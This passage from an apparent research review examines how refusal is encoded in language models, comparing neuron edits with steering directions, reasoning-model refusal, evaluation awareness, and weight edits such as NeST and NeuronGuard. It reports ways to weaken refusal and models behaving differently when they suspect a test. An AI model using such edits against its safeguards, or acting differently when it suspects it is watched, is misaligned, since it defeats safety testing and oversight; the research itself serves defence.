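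The conflict may come from what each study measured. Bin Safi compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, while Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared harmful replies with safe ones. A difference in means also includes every feature that differs between the two groups, so languages could share most of that difference even if their top five features differ. Layer depth could also contribute, since Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that languages generally shared more safety features in Gemma's middle layers than in its late ones.

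No study described here tested neurons and directions on the same languages. In the nearest comparison, both experiments used Qwen3 8B and translations of AdvBench. Switching off the shared attention neurons raised attack success from 18.1% to 27.6%, reversing about 12% of refusals, while the directions reversed at least 33%. This suggests that a direction carries more of the refusal signal between languages, but the languages and scoring differed, and Bin Safi calibrated the layer and strength for each model. The experiments also didn't match the size of the edits or the damage they did.

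### Where a reasoning model decides to refuse

An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse before it writes its first word. A reasoning model can decide at any point in its chain of thought, so an edit applied at the end of the prompt may not control whether it refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) studies four open models. Three learned to reason by imitating a larger model (distillation). OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, with reinforcement learning and explicitly taught it to reason about safety policies.

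For each of 1,946 prompts, they sampled five chains of thought and then five replies to each chain, and scored every reply from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If there were only two chains, one always leading to refusal and the other always to compliance, the standard deviation of the scores would be 0.5 across all replies but 0 within each chain. The gap between the overall and within-chain figures measures how much the outcome depends on which chain the model writes.

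Holding the chain of thought fixed greatly reduced the variation in refusals in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003. The standard deviation of five replies tends to be slightly lower than that of 25, but for a prompt with even odds of refusal, this would lower it only from about 0.49 to 0.43. On many prompts, the models refused every time whichever chain they wrote, so the result mainly concerns borderline cases.

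The researchers then chose 32 prompts for which the chain of thought largely determined the outcome. They kept the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and had the model rewrite everything that followed. In a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the first few sentences usually determined the outcome, and sometimes the first alone did. Openings with nearly the same meaning could lead consistently to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. The training method could explain this difference, but the models also differ in size.

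The openings had broadly similar effects in a distilled Qwen model that had learned from the same teacher. A researcher can give the same sentence to both models, but a neuron or direction in one has no automatic counterpart in the other.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also projected a difference in means out of the hidden states. Harmful compliance rose in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Scores on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. Winninger similarly found that removing one direction had little effect on refusal in the larger Qwen 3 models.

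### Steering with and without the chain of thought

*Beyond a Single Direction* more directly separates the effect of the hidden state from that of the written reasoning, using the same distilled Llama model. The researchers chose 100 harmful requests that the model always refused and steered it away from refusal with a difference-in-means direction. They either kept the original chain of thought, removed it, or let the model write a new one during steering. In a final test, they gave the model the chain it had written under steering, but no longer steered it.

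| Direction taken from | Chain of thought | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Original | 0% |
| End of the prompt | Original | 39% |
| End of the chain of thought | Original | 43% |
| End of the prompt | Removed | 70% |
| End of the prompt | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No steering | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

The original reasoning appears to help maintain refusal, since steering was much less effective while that text remained in place. Part of the 70% figure may come from removing the reasoning rather than from steering, because a model trained to reason first might refuse less often when it cannot. The researchers report no test that removes the chain of thought without steering.

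The last two rows are better evidence that the hidden state and the text work together. Steering alone reversed 39% of refusals, and the rewritten text alone reversed 48%. If the two acted independently, together they would reverse

1 − (1 − 0.39)(1 − 0.48) = 68%

The actual figure was 94%. One explanation is that each intervention pushes the model part of the way towards a threshold, so on many prompts the model still refuses under either one alone but not under both. The exact numbers deserve some caution because they come from one model and 100 prompts. The researchers also varied the steering layer and appear to report the best result in each condition.

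These results limit what we can conclude from editing a single hidden state. The state at the end of the prompt is only one influence on the decision, because every later token also depends on the reasoning written since. An experiment that keeps the text fixed can badly underestimate an edit's effect, as the difference between 39% and 94% shows. Cheng and colleagues' circuits and Chen and colleagues' change scores came from comparing activations on fixed text, so neither measures how an edit would change a long chain of reasoning.

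Steering can also affect a model's output after it stops. Nearly half of the refusals stayed reversed because the text generated during steering was still in the model's context. A developer who steers only briefly should therefore check the rest of the conversation too.

Both studies weakened refusal, so they do not show whether a model's reasoning would counteract an edit meant to strengthen refusal. Neither study edited neurons. Repeating the experiment with a set of neurons, once with the original reasoning and once with newly written reasoning, would show whether the effect of editing neurons depends on the reasoning text as much as the effect of editing a direction does.

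## Evaluation awareness and refusal in the same neurons

Feng and colleagues edited neurons and steered with a direction in the same reasoning model, on the same prompts. They studied evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used for real. A reasoning model sometimes states this awareness in its chain of thought, for example by writing that the user may be checking whether it follows guidelines. The awareness may also be unstated, present in its activations but not in the text.

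A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in it much as it would with real users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model too often remarked that it was being tested. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) summarises a study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. In that study, models mentioned being tested in about 3–6% of replies to safety benchmarks, and in those replies they refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often.

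The gap depends on which kind of test the model mentions. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sampled 500 replies from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts. The model refused 35% of the time when it mentioned no test, 43% when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, and 80% when it wrote that the user was testing its safety. The model may refuse prompts that look like safety tests anyway, so these figures do not show that awareness causes refusal.

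### What steering left open

To test whether evaluation awareness affects behaviour, researchers have steered models away from it. Feng and colleagues describe a 2026 paper in which Hua and others did this in a model organism, a model deliberately given a problem so that researchers can study it. Their steering vector was a difference in means over 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". Steering towards the real-user side made the model behave in tests more as it would in deployment, even when the prompt still contained a cue that it was being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering against features for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

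A model that refuses less after such steering may have stopped suspecting a test. But the vector may also have pushed the hidden state away from refusal directly, as Li and colleagues' trait vectors did. Zhuang and Aranguri cite findings that make this second explanation hard to rule out. Directions that suppress awareness overlap with directions for the user's intent, and unrelated control vectors can suppress awareness as effectively as a dedicated vector.

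It is even unclear whether evaluation awareness raises or lowers compliance with harmful requests. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered awareness in several open models. According to *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, which summarises that work, steering QwQ towards awareness raised its compliance with harmful tasks presented as real from 36.2% to 56.3%. In Feng's experiments on QwQ-32B, steering away from awareness also raised compliance.

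The two results may concern different kinds of suspicion. A model may help more readily if it takes a task for an exercise, and be more careful if it suspects a safety test. Feng's team counted only suspicions of a test, not suspicions that the scenario was fictional.

### Finding the neurons

QwQ-32B has 1,769,472 MLP neurons in 64 layers. The team ran it five times on each of AgentHarm's 176 harmful tasks, in which the model can use tools such as web search. A language model then read each chain of thought and quoted any clause that voiced suspicion of a test. Let V be the tokens of the sentences containing those clauses, and O the other tokens of the same chains of thought. For each neuron, the team computed

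dⱼ = (average of aⱼ over V − average of aⱼ over O) / sⱼ

where sⱼ is the pooled standard deviation of the activation. This score, Cohen's d, measures how cleanly a neuron separates the two sets. A neuron that averages 0.9 in V and 0.3 in O, with a standard deviation of 0.5, scores 1.2. A neuron that averages 6 and 5 with a standard deviation of 10 scores only 0.1, although its raw difference is larger.

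The researchers ranked neurons by the absolute value of d, so the list includes some that are less active when the model shows evaluation awareness. Of the top 1,000 neurons, 58% were in layers 32 to 52, whereas Herring and colleagues, who ranked by raw differences, found mostly neurons in the last few layers.

Because V and O come from the same chains of thought, a difference in topic between tasks cannot explain the scores. Only 3 of the 147 sentences used contained explicit refusal wording, so the search did not obviously target refusal. Among 20 of the highest-scoring neurons, nine mainly promoted words such as "test" and "testing" when they moved towards their average in V. One neuron in layer 44 promoted "refuse", "avoid" and "safeguard".

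### Neurons against a steering vector

Feng and colleagues fixed each chosen neuron at its average over O while the model read the prompt, reasoned and answered. Their main experiments used QwQ-32B and three training stages of the open model OLMo 3 32B. Before editing, between 12.6% and 51.8% of replies stated awareness of being evaluated. Editing 5,000 neurons, or 0.28% of the total, reduced this to at most 1.4%. Editing matched random neurons had little effect.

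Editing the neurons also suppressed stated awareness on benchmarks that were not used to find them. Editing neurons found with AgentHarm suppressed it on SorryBench, and editing neurons found in OLMo 3 with SorryBench suppressed it on StrongREJECT. On EvalAwareBench, with all eight cues that suggest a test switched on, editing 1,000 neurons lowered QwQ's awareness from 18.7% to 2.7%, though this experiment had no random control.

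QwQ and the final OLMo model largely kept their general ability. Neither model's average score fell by more than two points on any of the tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, with 100 questions taken from each. Each condition was run only twice, so a loss of a few points could have gone undetected.

For comparison, the team steered QwQ away from evaluation awareness by applying the vector from Hua's 16 prompt pairs at six layers. The table shows this steering alongside the neuron edit that had the most similar effect on refusal.

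| Benchmark | Edit | Replies stating awareness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | None | 14.0% | 31.0% |
| AgentHarm | Steering vector | 11.0% | 23.1% |
| AgentHarm | 10,000 neurons | 1.5% | 22.3% |
| SorryBench | None | 9.2% | 59.4% |
| SorryBench | Steering vector | 3.5% | 51.7% |
| SorryBench | 20,000 neurons | 0.0% | 50.4% |

On AgentHarm, steering lowered refusal by 7.9 points but stated awareness of being tested by only 3.0, and the drop in awareness was not statistically significant. Even if every response that stopped mentioning a test had also switched from refusal to compliance, that would explain less than half of the fall in refusal, so the vector must also have lowered refusal in some other way.

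Although the table matches the edits on refusal, the comparison still favoured the neurons, because the researchers chose them using QwQ's own sentences about being tested, while the vector came from 16 generic prompts. Heidari and colleagues rebuilt the 16-pair direction in six other models. It distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations, but its correlation with the models' stated awareness never exceeded 0.19. A difference in means between the hidden states in V and O would have been a better match for the neurons, but Feng's team did not report one. The table therefore shows that this neuron edit was more selective than this vector, but not that neurons are more selective than directions in general.

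### Awareness without words

A model could stop writing that it suspects a test and still act on that suspicion. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a certain coding style more often in tests than in deployment. They then resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable remark about a test. The style was still 7 percentage points more common in tests, and in a second model the remaining gap was 65 points.

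Feng and colleagues built a linear probe for unstated evaluation awareness to see whether their edit affected more than the model's words. They followed a method from *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). They asked QwQ whether each of 280 texts came from testing or deployment, supplied both answers, and averaged the difference in hidden states at the answer token. On 120 new texts, the resulting direction ranked a testing text above a deployment text 81% of the time.

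When the team replayed passages in which QwQ had remarked on a test, editing 30,000 chosen neurons lowered the probe score by 4.09, compared with 0.48 for random neurons. The text was identical in both cases, so the drop cannot come from missing words. On prompts alone, before any reasoning, the score fell by 1.98 with the chosen neurons and by 1.07 with random ones, so about half of the effect came from disturbing that many neurons, regardless of which ones.

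It is also uncertain what such probes measure. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that they may respond to the layout of benchmark questions rather than to being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites evidence that training on pairs in which format varies independently of context recovers a genuine signal. Feng's direction is less exposed to the problem because each text appears with both answers, so its format cancels out. Format could still have raised the 81% figure, because the probe was checked on testing texts that were not the same as the deployment texts.

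In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), probes also predicted unstated awareness poorly. The best of ten probes had a median score of 0.661 across four benchmarks, where guessing would score 0.5.

### Refusal falls even when nobody mentions a test

The neuron edit could reduce refusal simply because it removes remarks about a test from the model's reasoning, which influences its answer. Feng and colleagues checked this on about 400 SorryBench questions per run for which QwQ did not mention a test either with or without the edit. The table gives the change in refusal in percentage points. The figures for random neurons are calculated from the differences the team reports.

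| Neurons edited | Awareness neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| 5,000 | −3.1 | −1.7 |
| 10,000 | −5.5 | −1.4 |
| 20,000 | −9.3 | +0.4 |
| 30,000 | −10.1 | −2.0 |

With 10,000 neurons or more, refusal fell clearly further than under the random control even though there were no remarks to remove, so the neurons must affect refusal in some other way.

In the table, editing the top 1,000 neurons hardly changed refusal, and on AgentHarm the same edit cut stated awareness while leaving refusal close to its original level. As a group, the neurons that best distinguish awareness therefore seem to have little influence on refusal, and most of the overlap appears as the set grows. Some neurons lower in the ranking may affect refusal more than awareness, so the set as a whole can influence both behaviours even if some of its neurons mainly influence one. Nobody has yet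 tested this by editing the lower-ranked neurons without the top 1,000.

In each layer, the team marked the 0.1% of neurons whose write vectors were most closely aligned, positively or negatively, with the refusal direction. These neurons were four to six times as common in the awareness sets as in matched random sets, but they made up only 111 of the 30,000 awareness neurons. The average alignment across all 30,000 was barely above chance.

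### Keeping the component along the refusal direction

If the neurons reduce refusal by writing less along the refusal direction, restoring that part of their output should bring refusals back without bringing back awareness. Let o be a layer's normal MLP output and Δ the total shift that the plain edit makes to it. The refusal-preserving version, which is the hybrid edit from the earlier toy example, replaces o + Δ with

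o + PΔ, where P = I − r̂r̂ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and r̂ is the unit refusal direction, so PΔ is Δ without its component along r̂.

The team computed a separate r̂ for each layer as the difference in means between prompts that QwQ nearly always refused and prompts it nearly always answered, but they did not test each direction causally. The protection is also local, since PΔ can still cause later layers to write less along their own refusal directions.

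On AgentHarm, the refusal-preserving edit suppressed stated awareness about as well as the plain edit and restored part of the lost refusal. One task was to produce hateful posts about refugees. The unedited model refused and wrote that the task might be a test. With the plain edit, the model published the posts in the simulated environment. With the refusal-preserving edit, it refused without mentioning a test.

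### Dividing up the fall in refusal

Editing 10,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on SorryBench from 59.7% to 54.0% with the plain edit and to 57.3% with the refusal-preserving edit. The two edits differ only in what they write along r̂, so that component accounts for 3.3 of the 5.7 points lost. The researchers split the remaining 2.4 points by whether the unedited reply had mentioned a test. If it had, they attributed the change to the absence of that text, and otherwise to unstated awareness or some other internal change. The table gives each share of the total fall, with 95% intervals in brackets.

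| Neurons edited | Fall in refusal | Missing text | Other internal change | Writing along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

Removing mentions of a test explains little of the fall in refusals, but fewer than one in ten of the unedited replies contained such a mention. QwQ refused in about 94% of those replies. Their removal could matter more on a benchmark where a model mentions a test half the time.

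The middle share is an upper limit on the role of unstated awareness because it would also include general disruption and any refusal signal that r̂ misses. Wollschläger and colleagues found that models can have several independent refusal directions, so a more complete set of directions might restore more of the lost refusals.

Ranking the neurons identified those whose removal lowers both evaluation awareness and refusal, and their fixed write vectors showed one way this happens. Choosing fewer neurons avoided much of the overlap. In the larger sets, cancelling the refusal part of each neuron's contribution required a direction, because a neuron edit alone can only scale the whole write vector. Close to half of the fall in refusal remained even after that part was cancelled.

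An evaluator might suppress awareness to get a truer safety score. If they used the plain edit on 20,000 neurons, they would see refusal drop by 9.3 points and might conclude that the test had overstated the model's safety by that much. Feng and colleagues suggest using such edits only if they preserve the refusal component.

That advice assumes that the refusal component is separate from awareness, which the experiment does not establish. If a neuron that activates when the model suspects a test also writes along the refusal direction, that would be one way for suspicion to make the model more cautious. Preserving the component would then preserve the caution the evaluator wants to remove. The doubt about steering vectors therefore remains, in a narrower form. The study finds a path from these neurons to refusal but does not show how much of their effect on refusal comes from awareness.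 The team ran this analysis only in QwQ-32B and acknowledges that some of the neurons may be polysemantic or respond to low-level features of the text.

### How the neurons change during training

OLMo 3's developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training, so researchers can see when awareness appears. The stages are supervised fine-tuning on example replies, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that can be checked automatically. Feng and colleagues found similar rates of stated awareness after fine-tuning and DPO, and a much higher rate after RLVR. The number of neurons with a d above 1 or below −1 also rose from fine-tuning to RLVR. Chance is unlikely to explain this rise. Scores are noisier for a checkpoint whose replies seldom mention tests, and noise should produce more extreme values of d, not fewer.

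Bharadwaj and Kirk agree with Feng about RLVR but not about DPO. On 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks, fine-tuning produced a high rate of stated awareness, DPO cut it sharply, and RLVR raised it by about half on average. They attribute the effects of fine-tuning and DPO to the training data. On the same 6,735 prompts, 21% of the fine-tuning replies contained stated awareness, compared with 8% of the replies that DPO taught the model to prefer. No such data is public for RLVR. Heidari and colleagues used prompts from an honesty benchmark and saw a pattern closer to Feng's, with some sign of awareness in 3.4% of replies after fine-tuning, 3.8% after DPO and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. The effect of DPO may therefore depend on the prompts.

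Their direction hardly changed over the same period, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between stages from fine-tuning onwards. The general distinction between a test and real use seems to settle early, while the number of neurons that respond when the model writes about a test continues to grow. Feng's team warn against concluding that RLVR raises awareness by strengthening these neurons. Testing that would require holding the neurons fixed during RLVR and seeing whether the model still learned to remark on tests.

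## Training and editing safety at selected neurons

Most of the edits above act while the model runs, so a developer has to apply them at every token. A change to the weights doesn't have to be reapplied, and it stays with the model when someone copies it. Steering with persona vectors during training and training selected neurons to transfer safety behaviour across languages both change the weights. In an MLP neuron, a developer can change the input weights (which determine when it activates), multiply its activation by a constant, or change its write vector. The methods below differ in which of these they change.

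### Training the neurons that respond to harmful prompts

*NeST* changes input weights. Its developers ran safety-trained models on harmful and harmless prompts and recorded the highest value that each output of the gate and up projections reached anywhere in a prompt. An average over all tokens could hide a strong response to one revealing word. In each layer, they trained a linear classifier to separate the two kinds of prompt, then standardised its weights θ:

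zᵢ = (θᵢ − mean of θ) / (standard deviation of θ)

They kept the units with positive weights and z above 3, then grouped those that responded similarly across the prompts. During training, every unit in group c receives the same addition to its input weights. For a neuron with gate weights gⱼ, that is

gⱼ′ = gⱼ + δ_c

Everything else stays frozen. If the hidden state has 4,096 coordinates and 100 gate units form two groups, training sets 8,192 numbers instead of 409,600.

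The training set had 20,000 examples. Half were plainly harmful requests with refusals, and half were ordinary reasoning questions with answers. The developers tested the models on 1,000 jailbreak prompts, a type absent from training. They compared NeST with full fine-tuning, with the safety-neuron training of Zhao and colleagues, and with LoRA, a common method that adds a small trainable matrix product to each frozen weight matrix. The table gives averages over ten models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, with two classifiers as judges.

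| Method | Parameters trained | Successful attacks, Qwen3Guard | Successful attacks, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.5% | 17.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 4.1 million | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 116 million | 50.4% | 11.2% |
| NeST | 0.4 million | 1.1% | 3.9% |

NeST came close to full fine-tuning while training less than a ten-thousandth as many parameters. Its advantage over LoRA is less certain. The gap shrinks from 6.5 percentage points to 0.5 under the second judge, and the comparison used rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible version.

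These results show that a small number of parameters is enough, but they don't show that it matters which neurons are chosen. The developers report no version that trains random neurons, and Zhang, Xie and colleagues found that random neurons gave most of the safety gain in two of their three models. The selection may also reflect differences other than harm, because all the harmless prompts came from one collection of reasoning questions and the classifier could partly separate the two sets by topic or format. Neurons chosen with two different harmful datasets overlapped by 90%, but the harmless prompts were the same both times, so this test doesn't rule out selection by format.

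The set has no sharp boundary. Lowering the threshold to 2, which admits more neurons, reduced the attack success rate to 0.5%, while raising it to 4 increased the rate to 3.7%.

Average scores fell from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU, from 74.0% to 69.1% on ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and from 61.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K. The developers call these drops minor, but they don't report the same scores for full fine-tuning or LoRA, so it is unclear whether training selected neurons preserves ability better than those methods, which is the main reason to do it. The trained models refused only 0.9% of 500 harmless prompts, but these were other reasoning questions from the collection used in training, not questions that sound dangerous.

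The most practical result is a way to repair refusals weakened by fine-tuning. In ten variants of released models adapted for uses such as medicine, finance or another language, attacks succeeded 53.8% of the time on average. The developers reduced this to 0.8% by reusing the neuron groups they had found in the original models and training only the shared additions. They did not report whether the variants kept their specialist skills.

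### Adjusting safety and utility neurons together

*NeuronTune* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) learns a multiplier for each selected neuron. To find safety neurons, it records activations on a harmful question, first alone and then inside a jailbreak prompt. It uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each neuron's change in activation between the two affects the probability of a safe reply. A similar calculation on good answers to harmless questions gives a second set, the utility neurons.

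A two-level search finds the multipliers. The inner level adjusts a copy of them on one batch of safety and utility examples. The outer level tests that copy on separate examples and uses the results to improve the starting values, so that the multipliers work beyond the prompts used to tune them. The model's weights stay frozen during the search, but a developer could make the multipliers permanent by rescaling each selected neuron's write vector, since m(aⱼwⱼ) = aⱼ(mwⱼ).

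In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of adversarial harmful prompts rose from 10.8% to 49.7%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 3%. The model's MMLU accuracy fell from 64.4% to 60.9%. In Qwen 2.5 14B, refusals of the harmful prompts rose from 15.0% to 65.0%.

The refusal figures may overstate refusal because they come from a classifier that judges whether a reply's content is safe, and broken text may pass as safe. When Pan and colleagues skipped the search for multipliers, the measured refusal rate reached 93.7%, but the entropy of the replies (a measure of how varied the text is) was only 1.7 bits, compared with 5.3 for the full method, which suggests repetition. The paper's overall score combines refusal with entropy, but varied text can still be useless. On that score, NeuronTune beat the next-best method in Llama by only 0.722 to 0.715.

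A developer can choose how many safety neurons and utility neurons to adjust. With 500 utility neurons, increasing the number of safety neurons from 500 to 2,000 raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 41.3% to 83.7%, but lowered the entropy of replies to harmless requests from 6.1 to 4.3 bits. Adding utility neurons while keeping 2,000 safety neurons did not restore the entropy, which was 3.9 bits with 1,000 utility neurons and 4.3 with 1,500.

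Only 64 to 104 neurons were in both sets, depending on the size of the sets, so the trade-off in NeuronTune is unlikely to come mainly from neurons with two roles. Chen and colleagues found far more overlap between safety and helpfulness, but they ranked neurons by how much training changed them. A simpler explanation for the trade-off is that a single multiplier for all prompts forces a compromise, as in Chen and colleagues' training. NeST can in principle avoid this compromise by changing input weights.

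### Carrying safety from English to other languages

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* also changes input weights, but it calculates the change directly instead of training the weights. The paper reports that amplifying English safety neurons had helped some languages more than others. Languages with little training data shared fewer safety neurons with English, so amplification often strengthened the wrong neurons.

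Their edit tries to make the safety neurons respond to harmful prompts in another language as they do in English. Let X hold the hidden states for harmful prompts in that language, H the hidden states for harmless prompts, W the safety neurons' input weights, and Y the activations that those neurons have in English. The researchers choose the change ΔW that minimises

‖XΔW − D‖² + γ‖HΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖², where D = Y − XW

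The first term closes the gap to English, the second limits the effect on harmless prompts, and the third keeps the change small. Suppose a harmful prompt has the hidden state (1, 1), a harmless one has (1, 0), and a neuron's response to the harmful prompt is too low by 1. Adding (0, 1) to the neuron's weights raises its response to the harmful prompt by 1 and leaves its response to the harmless prompt unchanged. If the two prompts had the same hidden state, no edit to the weights could raise one response without raising the other.

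The table shows how many replies to 313 harmful prompts were unsafe before and after the edit.

| Model | English | Japanese | Hebrew | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 → 0 | 149 → 81 | 109 → 115 | 179 → 144 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 4 | 79 → 34 | 39 → 46 | 110 → 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61 → 14 | 81 → 15 | 100 → 41 | 157 → 112 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 → 3 | 39 → 9 | 48 → 24 | 98 → 60 |

Bengali, which had the most unsafe replies in every model, improved by only 20% to 41%, compared with 46% to 81% for Japanese. Hebrew became slightly worse in both Llama models. The edit mostly preserved general ability, as scores on a multilingual version of MMLU changed by less than one point in three of these models and fell by 2.3 points in the other. MPO, a training method, reduced unsafe replies more than the edit did in all five Qwen models tested, while the edit did better in both Llama models.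 Using the two together worked best in all seven.

In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a set of neurons chosen by a linear classifier worked slightly better than the safety neurons, with 14.9% of replies unsafe instead of 17.5%. This is another sign that such sets are not unique. Limiting the rank of ΔW to 4 worked about as well as limiting it to 512. At rank 4, the changes to all the selected neurons' input weights in a layer are mixtures of four directions in the hidden state, so a few directions are enough to describe an edit that targets neurons.

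### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, use a direction to decide which components to edit and by how much. For each attention or MLP block, they compute v, a difference in means between its outputs in replies with and without the target behaviour. They then edit the matrix Wᵢ through which a single attention head or MLP neuron writes to the hidden state. For a neuron, Wᵢ is just the write vector. The edit is

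ΔWᵢ = λᵢ v̂ k̂ᵢᵀ, with k̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀv / ‖Wᵢᵀv‖

where v̂ is v scaled to length one. The component's output therefore changes only along v, and the change is largest on inputs for which the component already wrote most strongly along v, in either direction. The strength λᵢ depends on how well the component's average output lines up with v. If μᵢ is its average activation,

gᵢ = cos(v, Wᵢμᵢ)

λᵢ = sign(gᵢ) × max(|gᵢ| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

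The settings ρ and α control the size and sparsity of the edit, and any component with |gᵢ| below ρα stays as it was.

In the toy layer from the first section, the three write vectors have cosines of 0.8, 0.96 and 0.6 with the refusal direction r. With ρ = 1 and α = 0.7, the edit strengths are 0.33, 0.87 and 0, so the edit adds 0.33r to the first write vector and 0.87r to the second. On the first token, where these neurons have activations of 2 and 1, the layer's output gains 1.53 along r. On the second token, where neuron 2 is inactive, it gains 0.67, whereas ordinary steering would add the same amount on both tokens.

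The score gᵢ does not depend on how active a component is, so neuron 2 gets the larger edit even though neuron 1 contributes more to refusal. Sun and colleagues left activity out because, when they included the size of the output in the score, layers with large activations dominated and the edited Llama 2 7B nearly stopped working.

The table compares Steer2Edit with other methods. "Ability" is average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. The scaling method multiplies the activations of selected units. Its row shows the setting the researchers chose as a good balance.

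| Model | Method | Jailbreaks refused | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Scaling selected units | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | None | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Steering, strength 1 | 78.9% | 48.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Steering, strength 1.5 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | Steer2Edit | 97.0% | 35.7% |
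| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | None | 73.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | Steering, strength 0.5 | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | Steer2Edit | 98.2% | 76.0% |

Steer2Edit barely reduced Qwen's abilities, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 16 points, and its GSM8K score fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. No steering strength made that Llama model nearly as safe as Steer2Edit did, but many developers would not accept such a loss of ability.

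The best evidence for Steer2Edit is that it led the model to refuse more jailbreaks than steering did when both raised refusals of harmless questions by about the same amount. Llama 2 7B already refused 60.1% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Steer2Edit raised this to 66.4%, and steering at strength 0.5 raised it to 65.8%. The model refused 88.1% of jailbreaks with Steer2Edit and 60.5% with steering at that strength. Part of the advantage may come from tuning, since Steer2Edit has three settings to adjust and steering has one.

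The best safety edits mostly changed a small number of attention heads. Editing only MLP neurons improved safety less and damaged ability sooner. Zhao and colleagues likewise found most of their safety neurons in attention. Yet NeST nearly eliminated successful attacks by training only MLP neurons. Training one part of a model can evidently produce refusals even if other parts normally contribute more.

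### Making safety depend on more neurons

If refusal depends on a few neurons, those neurons are a weak point, and researchers have demonstrated attacks on small sets of them. Some developers therefore try to spread safety behaviour across more of the model. SafeNeuron, a 2026 method by Wang and others, identifies the safety neurons once and freezes them during preference training, so the rest of the model must learn from the new safety examples.

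Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, switch the neurons off instead. In each layer, a linear classifier separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the method selects the 5% of neurons with the largest positive weights. It then runs the model on harmful prompts twice, once normally and once with those neurons set to zero, and minimises

L = L_normal + L_ablated + KL(ablated ‖ normal)

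The first two terms penalise the model for failing to refuse in each run, and the third keeps its predictions similar in both. The selected neurons cannot contribute to the refusal in the second run, so training has to make other neurons produce it. If the safety gradient and the gradient for the task that the developer is teaching the model point in opposing directions, the method picks one at random and removes the part of it that opposes the other.

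The method has to search for the neurons again as the weights change. Suppose refusal depends on neuron A at first. Training with A switched off makes neuron B produce refusal too. If the method kept switching off only A, B alone would be enough to satisfy the loss, and refusal would still depend on just two neurons. A new search finds both, and training with both switched off makes other neurons produce refusal as well.

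Gao, Quan and colleagues repeat the search every 200 training steps. When they used a fixed set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of a neuron-level attack rose from 4% to 29%. For each defence, the next table gives the attack's success rate after fine-tuning on film reviews and the model's accuracy on GSM8K after fine-tuning on mathematics.

| Model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, SafeNeuron | Attacks, NeuronGuard | GSM8K, no defence | GSM8K, SafeNeuron | GSM8K, NeuronGuard |
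|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 22% | 4% | 65% | 60% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 21% | 2% | 65% | 60% | 58% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 81% | 28% | 2% | 68% | 63% | 66% |

NeuronGuard also kept the success rates of five kinds of jailbreak prompt at or below 1% in all three models. The researchers report that it remained effective against attackers who knew how the defence worked.

The main gap is over-refusal, which these tests do not measure. Harmless prompts help to find the neurons, but the safety loss trains only refusals, so only the developer's task trains the model to be helpful. A model that classified film reviews accurately but refused almost everything else, including ordinary questions, would do well in these tests.

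The paper also includes a proof that the defence lowers an upper bound on attack success, but the proof fits the method poorly. It assumes that an attacker needs to compromise only one of s safety neurons. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attacker's chance is

1 − (1 − p)^s

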